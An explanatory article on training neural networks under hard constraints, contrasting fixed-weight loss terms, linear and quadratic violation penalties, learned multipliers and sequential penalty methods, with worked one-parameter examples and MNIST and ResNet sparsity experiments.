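# Training neural networks under hard constraints: sequential penalties, learned multipliers and fixed-weight loss terms

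## What is the difference between requiring a behaviour and discouraging its opposite?

Constrained training fits a neural network to do a task well while keeping some other measured quantity within a stated limit. The limit may concern unsafe answers, unequal treatment of groups, memory use, or the visible damage a network does to an image. Most practitioners instead multiply the quantity by a weight they choose, add it to the loss that training minimises, and check the result afterwards. The two approaches can look almost alike in code, but they define different problems, and a model that solves one may not solve the other.

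### Training as minimisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called its parameters (θ), and training is the search for good ones. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) gives the standard form. There are N examples, each an input paired with the right answer. The error on each example is how far the network's output lies from that answer, and the loss, f(θ), is the average of the N errors. The goal of training is to find the parameters that make the loss as small as possible.

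Training lowers the loss by using its gradient, ∇f, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Each step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. With a million examples, one exact step requires a million gradient computations, so practitioners estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples and take many quick, slightly inaccurate steps. One pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch. Ye motivates this approach with a dataset made of ten identical copies of a smaller one, where the exact gradient takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller dataset but yields the same step.

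Standard neural network training minimises a single number, the loss, and has no separate way to impose constraints. Ye presents algorithms for constrained problems but remarks that they are "rarely used in network training", because practitioners avoid formulating such large problems with constraints. Practitioners therefore usually express a requirement on behaviour as an extra term in the loss.

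### Three ways to write one requirement

In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. The network compresses each image into 20 numbers, then uses them to identify the digit and redraw the image. The task loss f measures mistakes in identifying the digit. The requirement is that the mean squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels must not exceed 0.01.

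Let g be that reconstruction error and b the threshold, 0.01. For a single image, the table shows the ways to express the requirement to a training algorithm, with both weights, c and τ, set to 100 for illustration. The violation penalty has two rows because it has two common forms.

| Formulation | Problem | Effect at error 0.005 | Effect at error 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-weight loss term | minimise f + c·g | adds 0.5 to the loss | adds 1.5 |
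| Violation penalty, linear | minimise f + τ·max(0, g − b) | adds nothing | adds 0.5 |
| Violation penalty, quadratic | minimise f + (τ/2)·max(0, g − b)² | adds nothing | adds 0.00125 |
| Constraint | minimise f subject to g ≤ b | model acceptable | model ruled out |

The fixed-weight problem leaves out the threshold b, but including it would not affect training. Replacing c·g with c·(g − b) shifts the loss by a constant, which has zero gradient, so every training step stays the same. The term therefore still favours a lower error after the requirement is met. An image with an error of 0.002, a fifth of what the requirement allows, still counts towards the loss at the full weight c, and training may give up some accuracy on digits to redraw the image even better. Lanzillotta and colleagues hold that below the threshold one should "stop requiring further improvement".

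Once g falls to b, a violation penalty and its gradient are both zero, and only the task loss drives training. Above b, the linear penalty pushes g down with constant strength τ, while the quadratic penalty's push weakens as the violation shrinks. At any fixed τ, a large enough gain on the task can still outweigh a violation, so sequential penalty methods raise τ in stages.

The constrained problem has no weight. It excludes any model with g above b, however well that model does on the task, and ranks the remaining models by task loss alone. It doesn't specify how to find the best one. A violation penalty is one way to search for it, whereas a fixed-weight term changes the problem being solved. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed weights, makes the same distinction. It criticises fixed weights on the constrained quantity itself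 but exempts classical penalty methods, which act on violations. The distinction is easy to miss because researchers call both kinds of term "penalties".

People can also judge whether a threshold is acceptable, whereas they cannot tell what c = 100 permits by looking at it. For example, they can look at a redrawn digit and say whether an error of 0.01 is tolerable. In a second application, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a network to hide messages in chest X-rays. The threshold was a minimum image fidelity in decibels, a measure that people who work with images already use. A memory budget for a model that has to run on a phone is just as easy to understand.

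A constraint is not always the right choice. Ramirez and colleagues distinguish requirements from preferences, and they grant that a weighted term may describe the problem better when a quantity only needs to be kept low or has no clear threshold. A hard limit would then be more exact than the facts support. Their example of a requirement is a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. A model trained with a fixed weight on unsafe responses may still produce a few of them in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody chose that trade-off.

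Stating a requirement as a constraint can also leave the problem with no solution. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) drops the task score and requires only that the loss on every training example stay under a threshold. Any model that meets this requirement is acceptable, and none is preferred over another. If the threshold is too tight for the network's capacity, or some examples have wrong labels, there may be no such model. A fixed-weight run on the same data would still return a model, without indicating that the requirement could not be met.

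### Every image, or the average image

The MNIST requirement applies to each image separately. Written out, it is a long list of constraints, one per training image:

gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0.01 for every i = 1, …, N.

This is a sample-wise constraint. An average constraint would limit only the mean:

(1/N) · (g₁(θ) + … + g_N(θ)) ≤ 0.01.

The difference is large in practice. With a fixed weight of 100, the network of Lanzillotta and colleagues had an average reconstruction error of 0.0086 on the training images over three runs, which comfortably satisfied the average constraint. But only 68.5% of the images satisfied the sample-wise constraint. Images reconstructed better than necessary offset those reconstructed badly, just as errors of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.020 average 0.008.

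Meeting a constraint on average does not show how often single inputs break the limit or by how much, as Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning*. The failures may be concentrated on particular users or operating conditions. Several average constraints make the problem worse. If half the inputs fail one requirement badly and the other half fail another, both averages can stay within their limits while no input meets both requirements. *Everywhere Learning* therefore imposes each constraint "almost everywhere", meaning with probability one over the data distribution, which includes inputs nobody has collected yet. Training has access only to a finite sample, so an algorithm can work only with the sample-wise list of constraints.

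Some requirements, however, are correctly stated as averages. Ramirez and colleagues, in their position paper, use a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. This lower limit can be written in the same form by changing the sign, so that 0.7 minus the average must not exceed zero. The requirement applies to the whole dataset, so no single example can satisfy or break it. The same is true of limits on the gap in error rates between two groups of people.

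The choice between sample-wise and average constraints also affects training on small batches. A batch of 128 images gives the exact value of 128 sample-wise constraints and no information about the rest. For an average constraint, the same batch only estimates the average, and the estimate may be below the threshold when the true average is above it.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Papers on this subject often promise "hard constraints", and the phrase can stand for three quite different claims.

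A constraint can be called "hard" because of how the problem is formulated, in which case it is hard before training begins. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) uses the word in this sense. There, a hard constraint is a condition attached to the minimisation, while a soft one is an extra term in the loss that leads to a compromise.

"Hard" can also describe a result on the training data, meaning that every constraint holds on every training example when training stops. Anyone with the model and the data can check this by counting violations. Stating the problem with hard constraints does not ensure this result. The theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues guarantees feasibility only in the limit of ever-larger penalty weights, and some images were still over the threshold when their MNIST runs stopped after 250 epochs. Given the theory, they were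 right not to regard this as a malfunction.

The strongest claim is that a network will satisfy its constraints for every input it receives in use. Researchers who make this claim usually build a correcting step into the network. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that provably keeps outputs within affine constraints (limits on weighted sums of the outputs) for all inputs. *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) adds one that moves a planned vehicle path towards the nearest path satisfying 200 limits on collisions, curvature and spacing. These guarantees vary in strength. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear constraints by making repeated small corrections to the output, and guarantees that the constraints are satisfied to any chosen tolerance, under certain regularity conditions.

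Papers use "hard constraint" in two senses: a constraint that the training problem requires to be met, and one that the trained network is guaranteed to satisfy in use. Lagrangian methods, which raise the weight on a constraint when it is violated and lower it when there is room to spare, are hard only in the first sense. Márquez-Neila and colleagues describe training of this kind as imposing hard constraints, because the problem it addresses has them. Wang and colleagues class it as soft, together with ordinary penalties, because neither guarantees anything once the network is in use. A reader who confuses the two senses will expect far too much of Lagrangian training. Lanzillotta and colleagues say of their own method that constraints on training data carry no guarantee for other data, and fixed-weight terms don't provide one either.

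### Feasible points, multipliers and KKT points

Three terms from optimisation theory make it possible to say exactly what a training method has achieved.

A **feasible point** is a setting of the parameters that satisfies every constraint. With one constraint, the condition is

g(θ) ≤ b.

The ideal outcome of constrained training is the feasible point with the lowest task loss. Often that point lies exactly on the threshold, because the task loss would fall further if the parameters could move past it. The downhill pull of the task and the opposing pull of the constraint then cancel, once the constraint has the right weight. That weight is the **multiplier**, λ:

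∇f(θ) + λ·∇g(θ) = 0.

A multiplier also measures how sensitive the best achievable loss is to a small shift in the threshold, an interpretation that Boero and colleagues rely on heavily. A large multiplier marks a requirement that substantially raises the task loss. If the best point is already strictly below the threshold, the multiplier is zero, because loosening the threshold slightly would not lower the loss.

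A **KKT point**, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a feasible point at which the two pulls balance for some λ that is not negative, and at which

λ·(g(θ) − b) = 0.

This last equation means that a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it sits exactly at its threshold. With many constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the balance includes the gradient of every constraint, weighted by its multiplier.

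If the constraints satisfy a regularity condition, the best point must be a KKT point, but other points can be KKT points too. This is because the KKT conditions use slopes and not curvature. Ye gives the example of x³, which is flat at x = 0 but has no minimum there. If we minimise x³ subject to x ≤ 1, then x = 0 is a KKT point with multiplier zero, even though every negative x is feasible and gives a lower value. The loss of a neural network is nonconvex and has many flat places, so a guarantee of reaching a KKT point is much weaker than a guarantee of finding the best model.

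All three terms appear in a problem with a single parameter x:

minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1.

Without the constraint, the loss is lowest at x = 2, which exceeds the threshold by 1. The feasible points are all values up to 1, and the one closest to 2 is x = 1, where the loss is 1. The slope of the loss there is 2·(1 − 2) = −2 and the slope of the constraint is 1, so −2 + λ = 0 and λ = 2. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best loss falls as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best loss from 1 to 0.9801, a drop of 0.0199, which is very nearly 2 × 0.01. There is no other KKT point, since a multiplier of zero would require x = 2, which is not feasible.

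A few lines of algebra therefore give the solution x = 1 and the multiplier 2. For a network with millions of parameters, nobody knows the multiplier in advance, so anyone who fixes the weight before training has to guess it.

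## Why can a fixed-weight loss term miss the requirement?

A fixed weight can replace a constraint when the task loss f and the constrained quantity g are both convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the function's graph never dips below the graph. In that case, f + c·g has a minimum at the constrained solution if the weight c equals the multiplier λ, as Ramirez and colleagues prove in their position paper against fixed weights. The gradients of f and λ·g cancel at the constrained solution, so f + c·g is flat there when c = λ. The sum is also convex, and a convex function is flat only at a minimum.

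They argue that neural networks generally fall outside this class. They add that even when a right weight exists, finding it takes a lot of work, and it is easy to change without anyone noticing.

### The right weight moves

The one-parameter problem of the previous section, minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, is convex. Its solution is x = 1 and its multiplier is 2. With a fixed weight it becomes

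minimise (x − 2)² + c·x.

The slope of this sum is 2(x − 2) + c, which is zero at x = 2 − c/2. A weight of 1 gives x = 1.5, which exceeds the threshold by 0.5. A weight of 3 gives x = 0.5, which is feasible but has a task loss of 2.25, while x = 1 is also feasible and has a loss of 1. Only c = 2 gives x = 1. If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 1, the right weight would be 3.

The right weight also depends on things unrelated to the requirement, such as the scale of the task loss. Multiplying the task loss by 10 moves the minimum to x = 2 − c/20. The best feasible model is still x = 1, but the old weight of 2 now gives x = 1.9, and the right weight is 20. If the requirement is written as an explicit constraint instead, its threshold doesn't have to change.

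Rescaling of this kind is common in real code. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to switch off some of their parameters, which saves memory. The method they built on divides the number of active parameters by the number of training examples, while they divide it by the total number of parameters. On CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, those two divisors can differ by several orders of magnitude, so a weight copied from one codebase to the other would put a very different penalty on each active parameter.

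With several constraints, the convex result requires a separate weight for each constraint, equal to that constraint's multiplier. This matters for sample-wise constraints such as the MNIST limit on reconstruction error. An image that the network reconstructs easily has a multiplier of zero, while a difficult one may need a large multiplier. A single weight of 100 on all images cannot match both. This helps to explain how the average error could be comfortably low while almost a third of the images broke the limit.

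### A problem that no weight solves

To show what can happen without convexity, Ramirez and colleagues use another problem with a single parameter:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ b, with 0 ≤ x ≤ π/2,

where b lies strictly between 0 and 1. On this interval sin x rises and cos x falls. The feasible values run from 0 up to arcsin b, the angle whose sine is b, and the best of them is the largest, x = arcsin b. For b = 0.5 the solution is x = π/6, or about 0.52, and the task loss there is about 0.87. The multiplier is b/√(1 − b²), or about 0.58.

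Adding the constrained quantity to the loss with a fixed weight c means minimising cos x + c·sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative throughout the interval, so the sum is concave and its minimum is at an endpoint. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Every weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails whatever b is. Every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which is feasible but has the highest task loss on the interval. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, so no weight gives the constrained optimum, x = arcsin b.

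Knowing the multiplier in advance would not help. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.58, the sum has zero slope at x = π/6, as the KKT conditions require, but that point is a maximum. The sum is 1.15 there, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.58 at x = π/2. Gradient descent moves to 0 if it starts a little to the left of π/6, and to π/2 if it starts a little to the right. An augmented Lagrangian method does find arcsin b, so the problem itself is not especially hard.

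A graph with task loss f on one axis and the constrained quantity g on the other shows each possible model as a point. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, is the set of models for which lowering either quantity means raising the other. All points with the same value of f + c·g lie on a straight line, and c sets its slope. Minimising the sum means sliding this line towards the corner where both quantities are low and stopping at the last possible model it touches.

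In the problem with x ≤ 1, the trade-off curve is f = (2 − g)². It bends towards the corner where f and g are both low, so the sliding line last touches it at a different point for each tilt, and raising c moves the result smoothly along the curve. In the cosine problem, the curve is a quarter circle, f² + g² = 1, which bulges away from that corner. The line passes the middle of the arc first and last touches the curve at one of its ends, whatever its tilt.

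These two curves illustrate two standard theorems set out in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). If all weights are positive, the minimiser of a weighted sum always lies on the trade-off curve. If the problem is convex, each point on the curve can also be reached with some combination of weights. Without convexity, there can be parts of the curve that no combination reaches.

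The problem comes from adding the two quantities. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest of the weighted quantities instead of their sum. It can reach both convex and concave stretches of the trade-off curve. On the cosine problem with b = 0.5, minimising the larger of cos x and √3·sin x gives the correct answer, x = π/6. But this function has a kink where the two quantities cross, which slows gradient-based training, and someone still has to find the weight √3.

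A perfectly straight trade-off causes a subtler failure. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves between a base and two regions and has to pass through the base to get from one region to the other. It can stay in a region but not at the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Suppose each step at the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a region earns a reward fixed in advance:

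- If the two regions pay differently, the best policy never visits the one that pays less.
- If both pay the same amount below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, leaving only half for two regions that need two thirds between them.
- If both pay the same amount above 1, the agent settles in one region and stays there.
- If both pay exactly 1, every step earns the same wherever the agent is. The required policy is then optimal, but so is every other policy.

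So no fixed set of rewards can ensure that the agent learns what it is supposed to do. This is compatible with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that for a general class of policies, hand-picked weights and constraints trace out the same trade-off curve. In the monitoring task, the right weights exist and the required policy is among the best policies under them, but other policies score just as well, so training can end with one of those instead.

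### Do real networks behave like this?

One-parameter problems and three-state agents prove that the failure is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it is in networks with millions of parameters.

Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, kept the same two losses and the same optimiser and changed only the model. Tuning the weight gave any compromise they wanted with one model, but with the other the trade-off curve was concave and every run ended with one of the losses ignored. They argue that the shape of the curve depends on which solutions the model can reach, so losses that are convex in the model's outputs do not guarantee a convex curve. Nobody can check the shape for a practical network, because tracing the whole curve is considerably harder than the original training problem. They expect most curves to be partly convex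 and partly concave, in which case a small change in the weight can move the result to a distant part of the curve, and the random starting point affects where it ends up.

Theory gives stronger guarantees for large networks. The usual losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in a network's outputs, although not in its parameters. If a network is flexible enough to come close to every function in some convex class, training it is nearly a convex problem over functions. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) uses this idea to show that, under some further conditions, every model that minimises the weighted loss at the optimal multipliers has constraint values close to those of the best feasible function. The bound on the difference shrinks as the network becomes more flexible and grows with the size of the multipliers.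 The model in the cosine problem has only one parameter, so it is far from flexible.

This result weakens the counterexample considerably, but it guarantees only near-feasibility, and only for average constraints. Without its conditions, as Elenter and colleagues point out, there are usually several minimisers at the optimal multipliers, and some may be infeasible. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that at least one of the minimisers is feasible, again for sufficiently rich models, but training may return a different one. When the losses are not convex even in the model's outputs, the optimal multipliers may determine only an average over several models, with no guarantee that any single one is feasible, according to *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026). All of these results assume that the loss weights are already right.

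The bound of Elenter and colleagues also applies only to requirements on a network's outputs. A memory budget limits the parameters themselves, so the argument about flexible functions does not cover it. The clearest evidence that a fixed weight can fail in a real network comes from a limit of this kind. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, with a fixed weight on its density, the share of the network that stays active. They tried weights across several orders of magnitude. The density stayed above 80% for most of that range and then suddenly dropped below 40%.

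That looks a lot like the jump in the cosine problem. But with only a handful of separate runs, we can't tell whether no weight produces the densities in the gap, or whether density changes so steeply with the weight that the right value fell between two of those they tried. Either way, a density of 60% would have been hard to get.

### Seven training runs for one limit

On a smaller network the density changes more smoothly with the weight, but the right weight is still hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an MNIST experiment by Gallego-Posada and colleagues, using a network with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units. Each unit feeding a layer has a gate that training can close, and the density is the expected share of gates still open. They aimed for a density of 50%.

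They searched for the weight by bisection. Two initial runs, with weights of 0.001 and 1, gave densities on either side of the target. Each further run used a weight halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the largest weight that had left the network too dense and the smallest that had made it too sparse. The search stopped once the density was within one percentage point of the target.

| Run | Weight c | Density | Training accuracy | At most 50%? |
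|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% | no |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% | yes |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% | no |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% | no |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% | yes |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% | yes |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% | no |

Each row is a complete training run of 150 epochs. In the original experiment, Gallego-Posada and colleagues also needed at least six runs. They concede that bisection is not the best way to search, but they also made the search easier by choosing starting weights they knew would enclose the target.

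The accuracy column supports the argument less well than the density column does. The run with c = 1 had a training accuracy of 99.97%, only 0.02 percentage points below that of the last run and equal to that of the densest network in the table, although Ramirez and colleagues write that it lost performance in reaching its low density. If the requirement was a density of at most 50%, the second run had already met it without a noticeable loss of accuracy. The next five runs brought the density closer to the threshold but gained almost no accuracy on a task as easy as MNIST, and the last of them slightly exceeded the limit.

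On harder tasks, an unnecessarily sparse network does lose accuracy. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet50, a larger image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, using learned multipliers to control the density. The best validation error was 27.51% with a target density of 50% and 29.65% with a target of 30%. Overshooting from 50% to 30% would therefore add about two percentage points of error, and a practitioner might well do several more runs to avoid that.

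The number of weight combinations to search rises quickly with the number of constraints. Seven values for each of two weights make 49 combinations, and some of the ResNet50 experiments had 48 constraints, one for each layer that could be made sparser. Tuning 48 weights by trial and error is impractical, so in practice people would give many constraints the same weight and accept whatever layer densities it produced.

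### Relaxing a rule without saying so

Finally, Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weight weakens accountability, because it turns a requirement into something that training may trade away, which lets people quietly relax it. In the MNIST runs, lowering the weight from 0.274 to 0.178 raises the density from 46.9% to 54.2%. This breaks the 50% limit, but the only edit in the code is to a number that means nothing to an outsider. To allow the same density under a constraint, a team would have to change "50%" to "55%", and any reviewer could see which rule had changed and by how much.

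This is a good argument for writing down a threshold, but the threshold doesn't have to be in the loss. A team can train with a fixed weight, measure the density afterwards, publish the figure beside the limit and reject any model that exceeds it. Constrained training needs the same check because a run may stop before every constraint holds, so under either method the rule depends on a public threshold and an honest measurement.

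The training method still affects how much pressure a team feels to relax the requirement. If a model fails the check after fixed-weight training, the team has to guess a new weight and repeat the full training run, so it may be tempted to accept a model that narrowly fails. The bisection above ended at a density of 50.5%, which was reasonable for a target of roughly 50% but would have failed a strict 50% limit.

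Ramirez and colleagues grant that many weighted terms were never requirements. Degrave and Korshunova list several, including weight decay, which discourages large parameters, and the bonus that some reinforcement learning methods give for varied behaviour. Nobody can say at what level either becomes unacceptable, so there is no threshold to relax. But if the trade-off curve is concave, a fixed weight will still miss the compromises in the middle, whether people regard the quantity as a requirement or a preference.

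A tuned weight is also often good enough. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning may produce an acceptable result with familiar tools. Research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, offers broader support. *AutoScale* (2025) reports that in many large experiments, plain weighted sums matched or beat more elaborate methods, even though in theory they miss the concave parts of the trade-off curve. This suggests that the missing parts seldom matter much for overall performance. The result is weaker evidence about requirements, because doing well across several tasks is a different aim from keeping one quantity under a set limit. *AutoScale* also calls finding good weights a major open problem, and proposes a way to find them within a single training run.

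This criticism does not apply to violation penalties, which Ramirez and colleagues exempt. Later work can overlook this exemption. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) calls violation penalties the default way to enforce constraints in deep learning. In discussing how hard their weights are to tune, it cites Ramirez and colleagues' position paper as a case for learned multipliers instead. Yet a linear violation penalty may recover the constrained solution exactly at a large enough finite weight, while a quadratic one generally does so only as the weight tends to infinity.

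## How does a sequential penalty method work?

A sequential penalty method trains a network in rounds, minimizing the task loss plus a penalty for constraint violations. After each round, it raises the penalty's weight τ and continues training from the current parameters. Each round is ordinary unconstrained training. As τ rises, violations add more to the loss, and the models from successive rounds move closer to satisfying the constraints.

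The idea comes from mechanics. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, Courant (1943) considered a stretched membrane, like a drumhead, whose edge can move freely. He added an energy term proportional to the squared displacement along the edge, which acts like a row of springs pulling the edge back to zero. Stiffer springs let the edge move less, and as the stiffness grows without bound, the membrane behaves as if its edge were clamped. Courant wrote that rigid constraints are "only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces". Fiacco and McCormick (1968) later wrote a book on sequential unconstrained minimization techniques, *Nonlinear programming*.

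### The algorithm

The version that Lanzillotta and colleagues ran on MNIST needs a starting weight τ₀ and a growth factor γ greater than 1. It repeats four steps:

1. Define the penalised loss for the current τ. For each image, this is the digit-identification loss plus τ·max(0, g − 0.01), where g is the reconstruction error. The penalised loss is the average over all images.
2. Train on that loss for a set number of steps, using small batches. Any optimiser based on stochastic gradients will do. They used Adam, a popular one that adapts the step size for each parameter.
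3. Keep the resulting parameters as the starting point for the next round.
4. Multiply τ by γ and go back to the first step.

In these runs, each round lasted one epoch. The encoder and classifier first trained for five epochs on digit identification alone, then for 250 epochs with the penalty. With τ₀ = 100 and γ = 1.01, the weight grows by 1% per epoch and reaches about 1,190 in the last epoch.

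The third step keeps the amount of compute manageable. A 1% change in τ barely changes the problem, so the old parameters are already close to a good solution to the new problem. If every round began from random parameters, each would require a complete training run, and the method would use even more compute than the seven-run search for a fixed weight described earlier.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove convergence for a slightly different algorithm. It uses the quadratic penalty and continues each round until the expected size of the gradient falls below a tolerance, which shrinks towards zero from round to round. That condition is hard to check on a large network, so the practical version runs for a fixed number of steps instead. It also uses the linear penalty, which worked better in preliminary runs. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover this combination.

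### Why small batches are enough

For sample-wise constraints, the penalised loss with the linear penalty is

P(θ) = (1/N) · Σⱼ [ fⱼ(θ) + τ·max(0, gⱼ(θ) − b) ],

where fⱼ and gⱼ are the task loss and the reconstruction error on image j. Everything inside the brackets depends on one image only. P is therefore a plain average over examples, just like an ordinary training loss, and the gradient from a random batch is correct on average whatever the batch size.

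A sequential penalty method requires only a small change to the training code. Every image contributes its task gradient ∇fⱼ, and an image over the limit also contributes τ·∇gⱼ. The method doesn't need to store anything about an image between batches, whereas a method that learns a separate multiplier for each constraint must store one number per image.

An average constraint lacks this structure, because its penalty applies max to the mean of the errors. For example, three images with errors of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.020 have a mean error of 0.008, so they satisfy an average constraint with threshold 0.01 and the true penalty is zero. If each batch contains a single image, however, two batches show no violation and the third shows a violation of 0.010, so the average violation across batches is 0.0033. Training would keep pushing the error down even though the model already meets the requirement.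 Larger batches reduce this bias, but in general only the full dataset removes it.

### Both penalties on the running example

The problem minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 has the solution x = 1 and the multiplier 2. With a quadratic penalty it becomes

minimise (x − 2)² + (τ/2)·max(0, x − 1)².

Above the threshold, the slope is 2(x − 2) + τ(x − 1). Setting it to zero gives x = 1 + 2/(2 + τ), which approaches 1 as τ grows but never reaches it.

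With a linear penalty, the problem is

minimise (x − 2)² + τ·max(0, x − 1).

Above the threshold, the slope is now 2(x − 2) + τ, which is zero at x = 2 − τ/2. That point lies above the threshold only while τ is less than 2. When τ is 2 or more, the penalised loss falls until x = 1 and rises after it, so the minimum is at exactly x = 1.

| Weight τ | Quadratic penalty: x | Quadratic penalty: τ × violation | Linear penalty: x |
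|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.667 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.091 | 1.818 | 1 |
| 200 | 1.010 | 1.980 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.001 | 1.998 | 1 |

The third column approaches 2, the multiplier. At the minimum of the quadratic form, the pull of the penalty, τ times the violation, balances the pull of the task, which is nearly λ close to the threshold. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization* (2006), points out that τ times the violation can therefore serve as an estimate of the multiplier, and augmented Lagrangian methods use this estimate. The same balance implies that the remaining violation is roughly λ/τ, so cutting it to a tenth requires making τ ten times as large.

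### When a finite weight is enough

The two penalties differ in the same way in other problems. Suppose that the constrained solution lies on the threshold and has multiplier λ. By the KKT conditions, the slope of the task loss and λ times the slope of g cancel there. A small move that raises g by δ above the threshold therefore lowers the task loss by about λδ at most. The linear penalty adds τδ for the same move. If τ is greater than λ, the move increases the penalty by more than it lowers the task loss, so the minimum stays at the threshold.

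A quadratic penalty adds only (τ/2)δ² to the objective for a violation of size δ. However large τ is, this is less than the loss reduction λδ when δ is small enough, so a slight violation always lowers the total. The total is lowest at δ = λ/τ, which agrees with the table.

A penalty is called **exact** if minimising the penalised loss once, at some finite weight, can give the solution of the constrained problem. With several constraints, a linear penalty needs a weight τ above the largest of their multipliers. Nocedal and Wright show that, under standard regularity conditions, a local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised loss for every such τ. The penalised loss may still be lower elsewhere.

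In a convex problem there is no such gap between local and global. Let θ* be the constrained solution. For any parameters θ and any τ ≥ λ,

f(θ) + τ·max(0, g(θ) − b) ≥ f(θ) + λ·(g(θ) − b) ≥ f(θ*).

The first inequality holds because max(0, v) ≥ v and τ ≥ λ. The second is the previous section's result that, in the convex case, f + λ·g has its minimum at the constrained solution. The violation at θ* is zero, so the penalised loss there equals f(θ*), its lowest possible value. If τ > λ, every infeasible θ has a higher penalised loss than θ*.

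A fixed weight on the violation can therefore work where a fixed weight on the constrained quantity fails. In the running example, a linear violation penalty gives x = 1 at both τ = 3 and τ = 300, whereas a fixed-weight term gives it only at c = 2. If the task loss is ten times as large, τ = 50 still gives x = 1.

The same property helps with thousands of sample-wise constraints, whose multipliers differ from image to image. No single c can match them all, but one shared τ is enough if it exceeds the largest multiplier. At the threshold, the slope of the linear penalty jumps from 0 to τ, so the penalty can balance an opposing gradient from the objective of any size between those two values. Easy images stay below the threshold, where the penalty adds no gradient.

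P is an average over N images, so each image has weight τ/N. The penalty is therefore exact if τ exceeds N times the largest multiplier. τ doesn't have to be enormous even for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, because the task loss is also an average. Loosening the limit on one image usually changes that loss very little, so the image's multiplier is usually small.

### The cosine problem again

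No fixed weight c solves the problem that Ramirez and colleagues use as their counterexample, minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ b on the interval from 0 to π/2. For b = 0.5 the solution is x = π/6, with a task loss of 0.87 and a multiplier of 1/√3, or about 0.58. With a linear violation penalty the problem is

minimise cos x + τ·max(0, sin x − 0.5).

Up to π/6 there is no violation, and the penalised loss falls with cos x. Beyond π/6 the penalised loss is concave, so its lowest value there is at one of the two ends, either √3/2 at π/6 or τ/2 at π/2. The right answer, π/6, is therefore the global minimum when τ is greater than √3, or about 1.73. A fixed τ of 2 is enough, because the penalised loss is then 0.87 at π/6 and 1 at π/2.

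Once τ exceeds the multiplier, 0.58, π/6 becomes a local minimum, as the theorem guarantees. But while τ is between 0.58 and 1.73, the loss is lower at π/2, which violates the constraint. With τ = 1, for example, the loss is 0.87 at π/6 and 0.5 at π/2. So in a nonconvex problem, raising τ above the multiplier may not be enough to make the constrained solution the global minimum.

Even if the global minimum is correct, training may not find it. Beyond π/6, gradient descent moves left, towards the solution, only if tan x is less than τ. Starting from x = 1.5, close to the right-hand end, this requires a τ of more than 14. Starting from π/2, no weight is large enough, because sin x is flat there and the penalty's slope is zero.

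This is awkward for a sequential method, which often begins with a low weight. With τ₀ = 0.1, the first round ends at π/2, and every later round starts and stays there. A run that begins slightly to the right of 0, with τ already above 0.58 and small steps, reaches π/6. The usual practice of training on the task first and adding the constraint afterwards makes sense when training can move smoothly from the task optimum back to the feasible region, but in this problem it can't.

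### What large weights do to training

The quadratic penalty is smooth, but it becomes hard to minimise as τ grows. Suppose the running example has a second parameter, y, and the task loss is (x − 2)² + (y − 3)², with the constraint still on x alone. Above the threshold, the curvature is 2 + τ in x but only 2 in y. Plain gradient descent then needs a step size below 2/(2 + τ), or x bounces across the threshold instead of settling. At τ = 200 that limit is about 0.01, and each step closes at most 2% of the distance between y and its optimum. At τ = 20,000 each step closes at most 0.02%, even though the constraint doesn't involve y.

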